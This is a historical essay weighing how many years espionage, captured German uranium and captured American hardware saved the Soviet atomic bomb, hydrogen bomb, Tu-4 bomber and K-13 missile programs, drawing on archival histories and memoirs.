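In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where its uranium would come from. It had barely prospected at home, and it did not discover until 1946 that the part of Germany it occupied had very large deposits. Until then it depended heavily on the uranium its troops and scientists could find in German stores.

The search began as soon as the Red Army reached Vienna, where two Soviet specialists collected nearly 340 kilograms of uranium metal. In May a larger group of physicists flew to Berlin wearing the uniforms of secret police colonels. Oleynikov cites a count of almost 40 Soviet atomic scientists who went to Germany. Kurchatov's whole laboratory had fewer than 100 staff at the time, so Oleynikov infers that work in Moscow must nearly have stopped for two months. The Americans took about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from an area that was due to pass to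 Soviet control.

Khariton and Kikoin found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a town called Neustadt and sent it to the Soviet Union. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that, according to Khariton, Kurchatov had said this find saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. The estimate is secondhand and concerns a reactor rather than a bomb. A year's delay to the experimental reactor would not necessarily have delayed the production reactor by a year, because the production reactor needed its own uranium and most of the early project's supply came from mines in Eastern Europe.

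Still, the captured uranium helped with the part of the program that determined when the bomb was ready. Kurchatov's figure of one year saved is as large as the lower estimates for all the spies together, though the uranium was war booty rather than espionage. The uranium may also have made the stolen design more valuable, for example if an unaided design would have been ready in February 1951 and the plutonium would have been a full year late without the German uranium.

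| | Test with the stolen design | Test without it | Time the design saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| With German uranium | August 1949 | February 1951 | 18 months |
| Without German uranium | August 1950 | February 1951 | 6 months |

In this example, a faster supply of plutonium triples the time the stolen design saves. A historian who credits the spies with 18 months and the uranium with another 12 would count some of that time twice, because losing both would have delayed the test by only 18 months.

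German scientists made a smaller difference to the first test. Oleynikov concludes that the Soviets could have built a bomb without them, but that the Germans certainly sped up the work, mostly in uranium enrichment, which the first bomb did not require because it used plutonium. An exception was the chemist Nikolaus Riehl, who became a key figure at the plant that made uranium metal for the reactors. After the test, he was the only German to receive the title Hero of Socialist Labor.

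### The Soviet design of 1951

The Soviet Union exploded its second bomb on September 24, 1951, almost 25 months after the first. Khariton told Higgins that it was a Soviet design, much smaller than the American bomb and twice as powerful. If the Soviets would have tested this design on the same day without ever having seen the American one, the theft saved them almost 25 months.

That assumption could be wrong in either direction. The designers of the 1951 bomb had spent years studying and building the American design, and had watched it explode. The Nuclear Weapon Archive describes their device as an improved plutonium implosion bomb, so it derived from the stolen design. Without that experience, they would probably have needed longer.

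Without espionage, Soviet designers might also have had their own bomb ready before 1951. From 1946 to 1949, copying the American bomb took up much of the time they could have spent on their own ideas. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, Beria refused to allow some of the 1951 bomb's improvements in the first bomb, so they already existed before its test. The rush to build one bomb also left the Soviet Union with an inefficient and dangerous production system, which took tremendous effort to put in order. The second design may therefore have been finished well before it was tested in September 1951. It was also smaller than the copy and twice as powerful, which a first bomb did not need to be.

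These errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody knows how large they are. The 1951 test makes two years a plausible estimate of the time the stolen design saved, but the estimate is rough and the true figure could be higher.

### The British comparison

Britain took about five years and nine months to get from its decision to build a bomb, in January 1947, to its first test, in October 1952. That was nearly two years longer than the Soviets needed after Hiroshima, even though Britain's Los Alamos veterans had the tacit knowledge that Soviet designers had to develop for themselves. Fuchs himself worked for the British program until his arrest, and Salon credits him with a key role in the atomic weapons of all three wartime allies.

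Britain had the design and some of the people who had made it work, yet still waited years for a bomb. That fits the Soviet evidence that fuel and industry set the pace. But the comparison can't show how long the Soviet Union would have taken without the design, because Britain had fewer resources than the Soviet Union for making fuel.

### The range that survives

The evidence best supports a saving of one to three years from espionage as a whole, and about two years is a reasonable single estimate. The upper limit is firmer than the lower one. The Soviet program obtained both highly enriched uranium and a new implosion bomb in 1951, so espionage could have saved four years or more only if the program would otherwise have fallen behind on both plutonium and uranium. Laurence's estimate of ten years is supported only by his own conviction.

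The lower end of the range is less certain, because espionage could have saved less than a year if Soviet designers had been able to master implosion while they waited for the plutonium. Khariton, who was in the best position to judge, evidently did not think so.

### Why a small saving may have mattered in Korea

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, ten months after the Soviet test. Stalin had earlier refused to back an invasion because he feared the United States would intervene. Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev, historians who studied the KGB's files on its American spies, argue that he changed his mind partly because he now expected his bomb to deter the Americans. If so, even a one-year delay to the test could have postponed or prevented the war.

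Stalin's behavior gives some reason for doubt. In 1946 he told a British journalist that atomic bombs were for frightening people with weak nerves. Carnegie Quarterly reports that Holloway takes Stalin's secrecy about the 1949 test as a sign that it had not made him feel secure. If Khariton was right about the plutonium shortage, Stalin had no usable bomb when the war began. The communist victory in China in 1949 also changed the balance in Asia, and it would have done so without Fuchs's spying.

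## The Soviet hydrogen bomb and the limits of stolen ideas

Klaus Fuchs, who helped the Soviet Union copy the plutonium bomb, also gave it American plans for a hydrogen bomb. Those plans did not work. American physicists lost faith in them during 1950, after Fuchs's arrest, but Soviet physicists kept working on them until early 1954.

A hydrogen bomb gets part of its energy from fusion, in which light nuclei join. The fuel is usually deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, sometimes with tritium, a heavier and much scarcer form. Fusion needs such extreme heat that designers had to use an atomic bomb to start it.

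### The Classical Super and the Teller-Ulam design

Starting in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller worked on a design later called the Classical Super, a long cylinder of liquid deuterium with an atomic bomb at one end. The bomb would ignite the nearest fuel, with some tritium to help it start, and fusion would then spread along the cylinder. In principle, a longer cylinder would give a bigger explosion, with no upper limit.

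*The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) describes how this plan failed. In 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and an assistant calculated that ignition would take far more tritium than Teller had assumed. For each kilogram of tritium they produced, reactors could instead have made about 70 kilograms of plutonium, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs. Ulam and Enrico Fermi then found that the fusion reaction would probably die out even if it were ignited, because the deuterium would lose heat faster than fusion could supply it.

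Early in 1951 Ulam suggested using an atomic bomb to compress a separate package of fusion fuel. Teller proposed radiation implosion, which uses the bomb's radiation rather than its shock wave to compress the fuel. Dense fuel burns more efficiently, so the new design no longer needed large amounts of tritium. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) says that most weapons designers of the time saw the design as a radical departure. The United States tested the Teller-Ulam design on November 1, 1952, in a shot called Mike, which released the energy of more than 10 million tons of TNT. The device weighed about 80 tons and was not a usable weapon.

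### The dispute of 1952

Five months before the Mike test, Hans Bethe, the wartime head of theoretical physics at Los Alamos, tried to determine how much Fuchs could have helped the Soviets. In his *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program* (1952), Bethe argued that calculations in 1950 had shown that every important point of the 1946 program was wrong. If Soviet physicists had started from Fuchs's information, he wrote, "it must have led to the same failure".

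Bethe thought the Soviets were unlikely to find the Teller-Ulam design on their own, because the Americans had reached it through a series of accidents. Los Alamos had happened to choose a radiation scheme over two alternatives for a test in 1951. Ulam had been looking for a way to use fission fuel more economically, not for a hydrogen bomb. Teller then saw how the two ideas could be combined. Bethe thought it would be a "most remarkable coincidence" if the Soviet project had followed a similar course.

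In his August reply, quoted in *"Different minds" in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story* (Gorelik, 2020), Teller said that the main principle of radiation implosion had already been stated at a conference in the spring of 1946. Bethe had not attended, but Fuchs had. Teller called the 1951 design "a relatively slight modification" of ideas generally known in 1946, and thought the Soviets might well be ahead.

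The argument was also about J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Wellerstein and Geist explain that if Teller was right, Oppenheimer and others had squandered an American lead, but if Bethe was right, Oppenheimer had been sensible not to support a design that could not work. Teller and Bethe therefore both had a stake in the answer, although neither was promoting his own achievements. Bethe called Teller's invention a stroke of genius, while Teller told Oppenheimer's security hearing in 1954 that it was "neither a great achievement nor a brilliant one".

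Neither of them knew what Fuchs had actually handed over. Fuchs told the FBI that he had not passed on radiation implosion.

### What Goncharov found in the archives

German Goncharov, a physicist who had helped design the Soviet bomb of 1955, published a three-part history of the program in 1996. He relied mainly on the Russian Presidential Archive, which was closed to foreign scholars, so outsiders could not easily check his work. Although he had reason to stress the Soviet designers' originality, he found that Fuchs had given away more than he confessed to, including radiation implosion. De Geer (2018) reports in *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* that the former intelligence chief Vladimir Barkovsky confirmed this at a conference in 1996 and showed sketches of the scheme.

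According to Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, intelligence prompted the first Soviet inquiries into a hydrogen bomb. Reports on an American "superbomb" began arriving in 1945, and that November Beria had a physicist question Niels Bohr about it in Copenhagen. Bohr thought such a weapon was unrealistic, but his answer did little to reassure Soviet leaders. From June 1946 a small group under Yakov Zeldovich studied a design like Teller's, a cylinder of deuterium that the Soviets later called the "tube".

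On March 13, 1948, Fuchs gave his Soviet contact in London a detailed description of the Classical Super. The description included a way to ignite the cylinder by radiation implosion, on which Fuchs and the mathematician John von Neumann had filed a patent application in 1946. Stalin received a translation in April. In June the Soviet government ordered the physicist Igor Tamm to form a theoretical group within 48 hours and check Zeldovich's calculations. The group included Andrei Sakharov, then 27.

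By that fall Sakharov had thought of a different bomb, the "layer cake", in which conventional explosives squeezed alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel. Another member of the group, Vitaly Ginzburg, soon proposed using lithium deuteride as the fuel, a solid that, unlike liquid deuterium, did not need refrigeration. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* accepts Goncharov's finding that the layer cake was an original Soviet design, though it resembled Teller's "Alarm Clock" bomb. Teller came up with that bomb eleven weeks after Fuchs left Los Alamos. The decree that created Tamm's group also gave the group no access to intelligence documents.

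The layer cake exploded on August 12, 1953, with a yield of 400 kilotons, about 20 times that of the Nagasaki bomb. Some 80 percent of the energy came from fission, and Bethe later called the device "a glorified booster", meaning an atomic bomb made more efficient by fusion. But unlike Mike, it could be carried by an aircraft.

### The idea that nobody used

Soviet physicists had a description of radiation implosion for six years before they understood what it could do. Gorelik blames secrecy. Zeldovich had access to the 1948 papers but missed the idea's potential, and in March 1949 Beria's officials refused to show intelligence material to Tamm. Gorelik thinks Sakharov, whose own design depended on compression, would have understood the idea much more readily.

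Secrecy doesn't explain the whole delay, though. Goncharov infers from a work plan Sakharov wrote in June 1949 that Sakharov already knew of the stolen ignition schemes. In March 1950 Beria had the 1948 papers sent over for Tamm to read, but the breakthrough was still four years away.

Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates* offers a more practical explanation. Soviet designers wanted to ignite the tube and thought a simpler scheme that relied on shock would work. They kept Fuchs's arrangement as a backup and never analyzed it. The Americans chose a version of it for their 1951 test, and the preparations helped lead Teller to the new design.

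The Soviets gave up the tube between December 1953 and early 1954, after several institutes had shown that the reaction would not spread. In a January 1954 memo, Zeldovich and Sakharov proposed using an atomic bomb to compress a separate layer cake, but they expected the compression to come from hot gases and disregarded the radiation. On March 1 the United States set off Bravo, its most powerful test ever. Soviet physicists concluded that the Americans had an effective design, and that it could be neither a tube nor a single-stage layer cake. They worked out radiation implosion for themselves within weeks.

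The American dates below come from *The American Effort*, the opening part of Goncharov's history.

| Step | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Physicists begin studying a deuterium cylinder | 1942 | 1945–46 |
| Program first has the idea of radiation implosion | Spring 1946 | March 1948, from Fuchs |
| Calculations discredit the cylinder | 1950 | By early 1954 |
| Designers settle on radiation implosion for the main bomb | Early 1951 | March–April 1954 |
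| First test of that design | November 1, 1952 | November 22, 1955 |

Other writers have looked for a later leak. Hirsch and Mathews suggested that Soviet scientists could have learned from Mike's fallout that the fusion fuel had been highly compressed. Bethe agreed that the three years between Mike and the Soviet test were about the time needed to use such a clue. But Sakharov had already proposed compressing the layer cake with a separate plutonium charge in January 1949, and he could not have learned how to do it from fallout. Holloway also reads Goncharov's evidence as showing that Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from Mike. A book by Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman credits an additional spy at Los Alamos. Historians called its case sketchy but worth investigating, according to Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008).

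Bethe was mostly right about the value of Fuchs's information, because it led Soviet physicists into the same failure as the Americans. He was wrong to think they were unlikely to find the working design. Teller was right that radiation implosion dated from 1946 and that Fuchs might have given it away. But it had not put the Soviets ahead, since they were still working on the tube in August 1952.

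### Time gained or lost

Fuchs's papers brought forward the start of serious work. Without them, the Soviet government would probably have waited until President Truman announced on January 31, 1950, that the United States would continue work on the hydrogen bomb. The Soviet government ordered the development of its own bomb less than four weeks after that announcement. This suggests the papers gave Tamm's group a head start of about 20 months.

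Espionage probably saved less time than that on the first bomb, because the government did not order production of tritium and lithium deuteride until 1950. Tamm's group had taken about nine months to devise the layer cake and its fuel. A group formed in March 1950 working at the same pace would have had both by the end of that year, and the layer cake might have been delayed from August 1953 to the first half of 1954. This estimate assumes that the Soviets lacked only the hydrogen bomb papers. Truman was responding to the Soviet atomic test of 1949, so without any espionage his announcement might also have come later.

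The time Soviet physicists spent on the tube has to be subtracted from any time espionage saved on the bomb tested in 1955. Goncharov calls the decision to abandon the tube the pivotal event that redirected Soviet work toward a two-stage design, and the physicists found the working idea within about four months. The Americans had also found theirs soon after the Classical Super failed. If Soviet physicists had dropped the tube in 1950, they might have saved as much as three years.

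But Soviet physicists might have made the same mistake without Fuchs. Teller had pursued the cylinder for eight years without a stolen document to mislead him. The Soviets also made a mistake of their own by pursuing a much larger version of the layer cake, which Sakharov promoted after the 1953 test. It soon looked unpromising, but a government decree kept theorists working on it.

The layer cake helped the Soviets recover some of the lost time. They went from the idea of radiation implosion to a test in about 20 months, as the Americans had, but they tested a bomb dropped from an aircraft, which the United States did not do until May 1956. Goncharov says the layer cake project supplied the lithium fuel and the methods of calculation. Wellerstein and Geist also think the layer cake was crucial to the later bomb, and not the dead end that American accounts describe.

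Fuchs's papers most likely saved several months on the layer cake and little or nothing on the 1955 bomb, which they may even have delayed. The gain came because the papers led the Soviet government to assign more physicists to the problem, one of whom then had a better idea.

### Inheriting the victim's mistakes

A country that copies unfinished research also copies its errors. Fuchs's 1948 papers gave theoretical support for igniting the first part of the fuel but assumed that fusion would spread through the rest, an assumption that doomed the design. Khariton nevertheless had the impression that long American research had put the design on a sound footing.

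The Soviets then missed the American calculations that discredited the design. Fuchs had left Los Alamos in June 1946 and was under arrest by February 1950, before American physicists finished them. Espionage can reveal a rival's corrections only if the source is still in place when the rival makes them.

Soviet scientists could trust the plutonium bomb's basic design because it had exploded at Nagasaki. No one had built the Classical Super, so the only way to check it on paper was to repeat the research, which was slow. In November 1947, Zeldovich's group reported that pure deuterium could detonate if certain reactions were frequent enough, but its analysis left out the spread of radiation and neutrons.

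The Soviets also could not easily tell which part of the material was valuable. It was mainly about the cylinder, and it treated radiation implosion only as a way to ignite it. Americans who knew far more about the work took five years to see that radiation implosion mattered more than the cylinder.

Suppose a stolen design has a one-in-three chance of working, and that it saves three years if it works and loses two if it fails. The average result is (1/3 × 3) − (2/3 × 2) = −1/3 of a year, a loss of four months. A state can reduce that risk by having another team pursue a different design at the same time, as the Soviet Union did from 1948 with the layer cake. The stolen design, the tube, still took up years of its theorists' work, but the layer cake gave it a thermonuclear weapon before the tube had failed.

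## The Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the B-29 bomber

The Tu-4 program began with American B-29 bombers that came down in the Soviet Union, not with espionage. In 1944, three B-29s that were damaged or short of fuel after raids on Japanese targets landed near Vladivostok, in the Soviet Far East. A fourth crashed after its crew bailed out over Soviet territory. The Soviet government kept all four and ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to build a copy.

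Keeping the bombers was legal at the time. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, explains that the Soviet Union was neutral in the war against Japan and that a 1941 pact obliged it to intern American aircraft and crews. Washington had refused several Soviet requests for B-29s, but it made no concerted effort to get the interned bombers back. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*, Washington put good relations with Moscow first.

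The case is a fairly clean test of how much a complete specimen helps. Soviet engineers had working aircraft but no access to the factories or to anyone who had built a B-29. They also had the flight and maintenance manuals that the crews had left aboard, and Soviet intelligence already held photographs and technical papers. FAS's *Tu-4 BULL* also includes a defector's statement that the Soviets had partial blueprints by 1943. If they did, Tupolev's team still had to measure the whole aircraft.

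### Taking the bomber apart

The B-29 was the most advanced bomber of the Second World War. Its crew worked in pressurized cabins, aimed the guns by remote control and could find targets by radar. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) puts the cost of the American program at about $3 billion, more than the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union had led the world in large bombers in the 1930s, but by the spring of 1945 it had only about 32 serviceable four-engine bombers of its own, all outdated Pe-8s.

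Soviet navy pilots began flying the captured bombers in January 1945, after working out the controls with an English dictionary. On June 6 the State Defense Committee ordered Tupolev to copy the aircraft. His engineers took one B-29 apart in a Moscow hangar, kept another on the ground as a reference and left the third flying for tests and training. They weighed, measured and photographed each of the roughly 105,000 parts and analyzed its material. A thousand draftsmen produced 40,000 detailed drawings of the parts.

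Smithsonian magazine counts 64 design bureaus and more than 900 factories, institutes and other organizations in the Tu-4 project. *История отечественной авиапромышленности* (Засыпкин, Костырченко and colleagues, 2011), a Russian history of the aircraft industry based on archives, gives a lower figure of more than 500 factories and institutes. Tupolev arranged for each ministry to name a senior official who would answer to Beria for late or faulty parts.

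Stalin demanded an exact copy because he expected one change to force others. A heavier instrument, for example, might need a stronger mounting and upset the aircraft's balance. Tupolev's team copied most strictly the parts an inspector would see, and changed a good deal in less visible places. They even reproduced the interior paint scheme and a repair patch on the fuselage. Leonid Kerber, a member of the team, later said that such details protected them from accusations of ignoring Stalin's instructions.

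### Metric sheets and American gauges

The B-29's aluminum skin was typically 1/16 of an inch thick, or 1.5875 millimeters. Soviet mills worked in metric sizes and had neither the rollers nor the gauges for that thickness. According to Military Review's *The first Soviet strategic bomber Tu-4*, aerodynamics specialists objected that 1.6-millimeter sheet would make the aircraft too heavy, while strength specialists would not vouch for the strength of 1.5-millimeter sheet.

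The complaint about weight sounds exaggerated, since a 1.6-millimeter sheet is less than 1 percent thicker than the original. A 1.5-millimeter sheet would have been a more serious change, removing 5.5 percent of the metal. The engineers calculated how strong the skin had to be in each place and used sheets from 0.8 to 1.8 millimeters thick. They could not measure the necessary strength on the specimen, so this part of the copying was design work. The finished Tu-4 weighed only about 1 percent more than the B-29.

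Electrical wire caused similar trouble. The next larger Soviet sizes would have made the wiring 8 to 10 percent heavier, and the next smaller ones would have lost too much voltage. After a long argument, the cable makers agreed to produce the American sizes.

### Engines, guns and instruments

Tupolev used a Soviet engine, Arkady Shvetsov's ASh-73TK, instead of copying the B-29's. It was about as powerful as the original. Shvetsov had long experience with engines from Wright, the American company that designed the B-29's engine and had licensed earlier designs to the Soviet Union before the war. The Soviets did copy the parts they could not match, including the turbochargers, which compress thin air so that an engine keeps its power at high altitude. They replaced the American machine guns with heavier cannon, and the radios with a newer American model that had arrived in other bombers as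 wartime aid.

The system for aiming the guns was harder to copy. A gunner could fire turrets up to 30 meters from his seat at targets 300 to 400 meters away. If the guns pointed parallel to his sight, the shells could miss by up to 30 meters, so a mechanical and electrical computer had to correct the angle for each turret. Soviet engineers managed to reproduce the system, to Tupolev's surprise.

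Onboard equipment was the main cause of delay, according to Засыпкин and colleagues. It took 20 times as much labor to make as the Pe-8's instruments. The Soviets had hoped to buy much of it in the United States, and their shopping list included radar sets, propellers, bearings, spark plugs, 60 kinds of instruments and 35 tons of stainless steel. As relations worsened, the Americans set conditions that Moscow would not accept, so Soviet industry had to make the equipment itself. The huge tires may have been an exception, since Smithsonian magazine reports that Soviet agents bought them as war surplus in the West.

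To copy a complete aircraft, the Soviets also had to copy part of the industry behind it, including the production of its alloys, insulation and bearings.

### From order to service

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| July 29, 1944 | The first B-29 lands near Vladivostok |
| June 6, 1945 | The State Defense Committee orders a copy |
| June 1946 | Original deadline for the first aircraft |
| February 28, 1947 | The first Tu-4 leaves the factory in Kazan |
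| May 19, 1947 | First flight |
| March 31, 1948 | The air force accepts its first Tu-4 |
| 1949 | The Tu-4 enters service in quantity |
| 1952 | Production ends, by the usual account |

Stalin allowed two years for the program, and the first Tu-4 flew about two weeks before that deadline. Smithsonian magazine, which calls the project an incredible feat, is right that it met this schedule. Засыпкин and colleagues are also right that the first aircraft flew a year late, measured against the original order, which had called for an aircraft ready for testing within one year.

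The aircraft that flew in May 1947 was far from a usable bomber. It lacked much of its equipment, and its engines lasted only 25 hours, enough for two 5,000-kilometer flights at 400 kilometers an hour. The Soviets spent another year waiting for parts from other factories and extending the engines' life to 200 hours. By the time the air force accepted the first Tu-4, the factory airfield held 59 aircraft that had not passed inspection.

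Not all of these troubles came from copying. According to Weapons and Warfare, early B-29 engines had a service life of only 15 hours. Both bombers suffered engine fires, as the director of the Tupolev Museum admitted in CBS News' *Piece By Piece*. The B-29s the Soviets had acquired were early aircraft with many faults, less mature than those the Americans were flying by the end of the war.

Засыпкин and colleagues report that the Kazan factory delivered 17 bombers in 1948 and 120 in 1949. Military Review puts more than 300 in service by the end of 1949. Aircraft from a second factory might partly explain the difference. Either way, the Tu-4 counts as fielded in 1949 at the earliest. The usual figure for total production is 847, but Засыпкин and colleagues give 1,295 through 1953, which is close to an old Western estimate.

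Western experts had thought such a copy impossible. Ingenium's *An American in Moscow* recounts that most dismissed a German newspaper's report of the project in November 1946. When three Tu-4s flew over a Moscow air show in August 1947, foreign observers assumed they were the three missing B-29s. A fourth aircraft, a passenger version called the Tu-70, then persuaded them that the Soviets were building their own, though it used the wings and tail of the B-29 that Tupolev's team had taken apart.

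### Was copying faster than inventing?

The US Army Air Corps asked manufacturers for a new long-range bomber in early 1940. The B-29 first flew on September 21, 1942, and entered combat on June 5, 1944, in a raid on Bangkok. The table compares this timeline with the Tu-4's, which starts with the Soviet order of June 1945. The Tu-4 entered service over the course of 1949, so its figures for that stage are ranges.

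| Stage | B-29 | Tu-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement or order to first flight | About 32 months | 23 months |
| First flight to combat or service | About 20 months | 19 to 31 months |
| Whole program | About 52 months | 43 to 55 months |

The Soviets took about nine months less to develop and fly their copy of the B-29 than the Americans had taken with the original, but they took about as long to put it into service. The often repeated claim that the Soviets copied the B-29 in two years is true only of the time to first flight.

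The Tu-4's conversion time is even longer, because it starts when the Soviets obtained their first B-29, in July 1944. More than ten months passed between that landing and the order to copy the aircraft. In total, conversion took between four and a half and five and a half years, even though the program had Stalin's personal attention and its staff worked under threat from the secret police.

The specimen probably made it possible for the Soviets to match the American pace despite much harder conditions. The Americans had a rich, undamaged economy and the world's best electronics industry. The Soviets were recovering from an invasion and had never made much of the equipment on the B-29.

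### Project 64 and the years saved

Tupolev was already designing a heavy bomber of his own when the B-29s landed. In September 1943, the Soviet government had asked him for a preliminary design and a mock-up of a high-altitude, long-range bomber called Project 64. Like the B-29, it was to have four engines, pressurized cabins and remote-controlled guns. A rival designer, Vladimir Myasishchev, worked on similar aircraft. These projects contradict the claim in Hackaday's *Stolen Tech* (2016) that the Soviets had no plans for a heavy bomber.

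Tupolev had a preliminary design for Project 64 by August 1944. FAS gives its planned range as 6,500 kilometers with 4 tons of bombs, while the finished Tu-4 could fly 5,400 kilometers with 3 tons. This comparison is biased in favor of Project 64, since it never got beyond a mock-up and new aircraft often fall short of their planned performance. But Tupolev believed in the design and brought an album of color drawings of it when Stalin summoned him in the early summer of 1945. Stalin told him to copy the B-29 instead.

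Copying the B-29 saved time because Project 64 could not realistically have matched the American pace. Smithsonian magazine dates Project 64's launch as a full project to January 1945. Adding the B-29's 52 months gives May 1949, and at that pace the copy would have saved nothing. But Project 64 was behind schedule in 1945 and, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment. Soviet industry was late even when it had American equipment to copy, and it would surely have taken longer to invent its own.

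Ingenium reports that Soviet commanders did not expect a Soviet-designed heavy bomber to enter service until the early 1950s. If that means 1951 or 1952, copying the B-29 saved two or three years. Hackaday estimates that a Soviet design would have taken about five years. Counted from June 1945, that design would have been ready in mid-1950, about a year after the Tu-4. Cold War Museum's *Contributed Short Stories* says Stalin expected it to take more than five years, which would make the saving somewhat larger.

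| Course without the B-29s | Bomber in service | Years saved |
|---|---|---|
| Project 64 matches the American pace | May 1949 | None |
| A Soviet design takes five years from June 1945 | Mid-1950 | About 1 |
| Commanders' expectation of the early 1950s | 1951 or 1952 | 2 to 3 |

Copying the B-29 saved less than three years. Subtracting the well-known two years of copying from the five years of design gives three, but those two years run only to the first flight.

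A saving of one to three years seems most likely, with about two as a middle estimate, though this is a judgment based on thin evidence. Neither Hackaday nor the Cold War Museum gives a basis for the five-year figure, and the expected date of the early 1950s might have been optimistic. Big Soviet projects often ran late, and if this one had slipped to 1953, the saving would have been four years.

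Most of the time saved probably came from copying the equipment rather than the airframe. Tupolev could design a large aircraft, and the airframe did not delay the Tu-4. He might have put copied American radar, gun controls and turbochargers into Project 64 and had it ready at about the same time. Stalin had a reasonable objection, since fitting copied equipment into a different aircraft would have led to the sort of changes he wanted to avoid. Still, a few crates of B-29 instruments could have been nearly as useful to the Soviets as the complete bombers.

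### Too late for the jet age

By the time the Tu-4 was in service, its design was nearly obsolete. The Soviet Union's own MiG-15 jet fighter, which went into production at the end of 1948, could fly at more than 1,000 kilometers an hour, while the Tu-4 reached 558. During the Korean War, MiG-15s shot down American B-29s, which showed Soviet commanders how vulnerable their copies would be to Western jets. The faster Tu-16 jet bomber began to replace the Tu-4 in 1954.

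Because the Soviets were copying a finished aircraft, their version was bound to arrive late. The B-29 entered combat in 1944, and the Tu-4 entered service five years later, when a propeller-driven bomber had only a few useful years left. If the Soviets had ordered the copy when the first B-29 landed in their territory, the Tu-4 might have entered service in 1948, adding perhaps a year to a useful life of only about five.

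Range was also a problem. From Soviet bases the Tu-4 could attack Europe, North Africa, the Middle East and Japan, but it could reach Chicago or New York only on a one-way flight. The Soviets experimented with in-flight refueling but fitted the equipment to only a few aircraft.

Although the Tu-4 might not have survived against modern fighters, it could still force the United States to spend money on fighters, radar and missiles. Smithsonian magazine credits the Tu-4 and its jet successors with prompting the Americans to build air defenses such as the Nike anti-aircraft missile.

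A Tu-4 first dropped an atomic bomb in October 1951, the year the Soviet air force began forming regiments to carry such bombs. Relying instead on a Soviet-designed bomber that arrived in 1951 or 1952 would have delayed this by little more than a year. Air & Space Forces Magazine therefore overstates the delay when it argues that without the Tu-4 the Soviet Union could not have delivered its atomic bombs for many years.

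### What Soviet industry learned

The longer-lasting benefit was to the factories. Засыпкин and colleagues credit the project with giving the Soviet Union turbocharged high-altitude engines, pressurized cabins for several crew members, radar for navigation and bombing, and remote-controlled guns, along with new alloys, synthetic materials and airtight riveting. In their view, it brought Soviet aviation technology to a Western level in a couple of years. The Kazan factory set up three new workshops, moved 2,200 pieces of equipment and retrained its workers. Tupolev's practice of holding ministries responsible for their parts later served as a model for the Soviet space program.

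Soviet industry learned these lessons more thoroughly by building an exact copy than it might have by building a Soviet design. A designer who knows that local factories can't make a certain bearing will usually design around it. Tupolev's suppliers lobbied to substitute their own products and methods, but he generally refused, so factories had to learn to make things they would otherwise have avoided.

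The Soviet aircraft industry also improved for reasons other than the Tu-4. By mid-1946 the Soviets had taken 66,000 machine tools, presses and other production equipment from Germany for their aircraft factories. In March 1946 the government ordered the industry to switch from wooden to metal fighters, for reasons unrelated to the B-29. The MiG-15's jet engines were based on British models that the Soviet Union bought in 1947.

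Later bombers were also much harder to build. In 1951 a Tu-4 took 70,000 standard hours of labor. In 1955 a Tu-16 took 255,000, and a Tu-95, the first Soviet bomber with truly intercontinental range, took 828,000. Part of the difference arose because factories had been making the Tu-4 for several years, while the Tu-95 was new. Even so, building the Tu-4 can have given factories only some of the skills they needed for its successors.

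Soviet industry would have had to learn many of the same things for Project 64, which also needed pressurized cabins, remote-controlled guns and modern navigation equipment. The B-29s let the factories start with working examples. If that saved them the same one to three years, the first Soviet jet bombers may also have arrived earlier. The gain for the jets was probably smaller, since Tupolev's designers could have worked on them while the factories were still learning.

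## The Soviet copy of the Sidewinder missile

The AIM-9B Sidewinder, an American missile that homed on the heat of a jet engine, weighed about 75 kilograms and was less than 3 meters long. The Soviet Union obtained pieces of several Sidewinders late in 1958 and copied the missile as the K-13, which it then improved and renamed the R-3S. The Sidewinder had perhaps two dozen moving parts and no more electronic components than a radio, according to *HOW SPIES STOLE ALLIED MISSILE AND SENT IT TO SOVIET* (The New York Times, 1968), whereas the B-29 bomber, which the Soviet Union had copied as the Tu-4, had some 105,000 parts. Despite the Sidewinder's simplicity, the R-3S took more than three years to enter service.

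### How the missile reached Moscow

In August 1958 China began shelling islands held by the rival Chinese government on Taiwan. Taiwan's F-86 Sabre fighters could not fly as high or as fast as China's MiG-17s, so the United States supplied Sidewinders. The aviation news site Alert 5 dates the first delivery to August 18. On September 24, over Wenzhou on the Chinese coast, Sabres fired six of the missiles and shot down four MiGs. These were the first aircraft destroyed by guided missiles in air combat.

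According to a popular story on the defense website Strasam, one Sidewinder stuck in a MiG-17 without exploding, and the pilot flew home with it. The story is probably true in outline. The missile reference site Missilery.info and other histories of the Soviet copy include it, though accounts differ on whether it happened on September 24 or 28.

The Soviets had more than this one missile to work from. Missilery.info describes another that fell into a muddy rice field in early 1958, but that date can't be right if Taiwan received its first Sidewinders in August. According to another account, the Chinese collected nearly all the pieces of three missiles that had missed. That is hard to reconcile with Alert 5's figures, which leave only two misses on September 24, unless some of the wreckage came from later fights or Taiwan's pilots overcounted their victories.

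The Press' *U.S. MISSILE IN CHINA* (1958), dated October 28, confirms that China had a Sidewinder within about a month. The newspaper article describes crowds filing past a captured missile whose nose was in fragments. The nose contained the heat seeker, the part Soviet engineers most needed. A missile that rammed a jet nose first would probably have had a badly damaged seeker too, so the ones that landed in soft ground may have been more useful.

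Moscow sent 31 specialists from 17 organizations to examine the finds. The Chinese handed over the missile parts but delayed giving up the seeker, and in return the Soviets agreed to share what they learned. By the end of the year, about 2,000 pieces, damaged to varying degrees, had reached OKB-134, a Moscow design bureau, where engineers first had to sort them.

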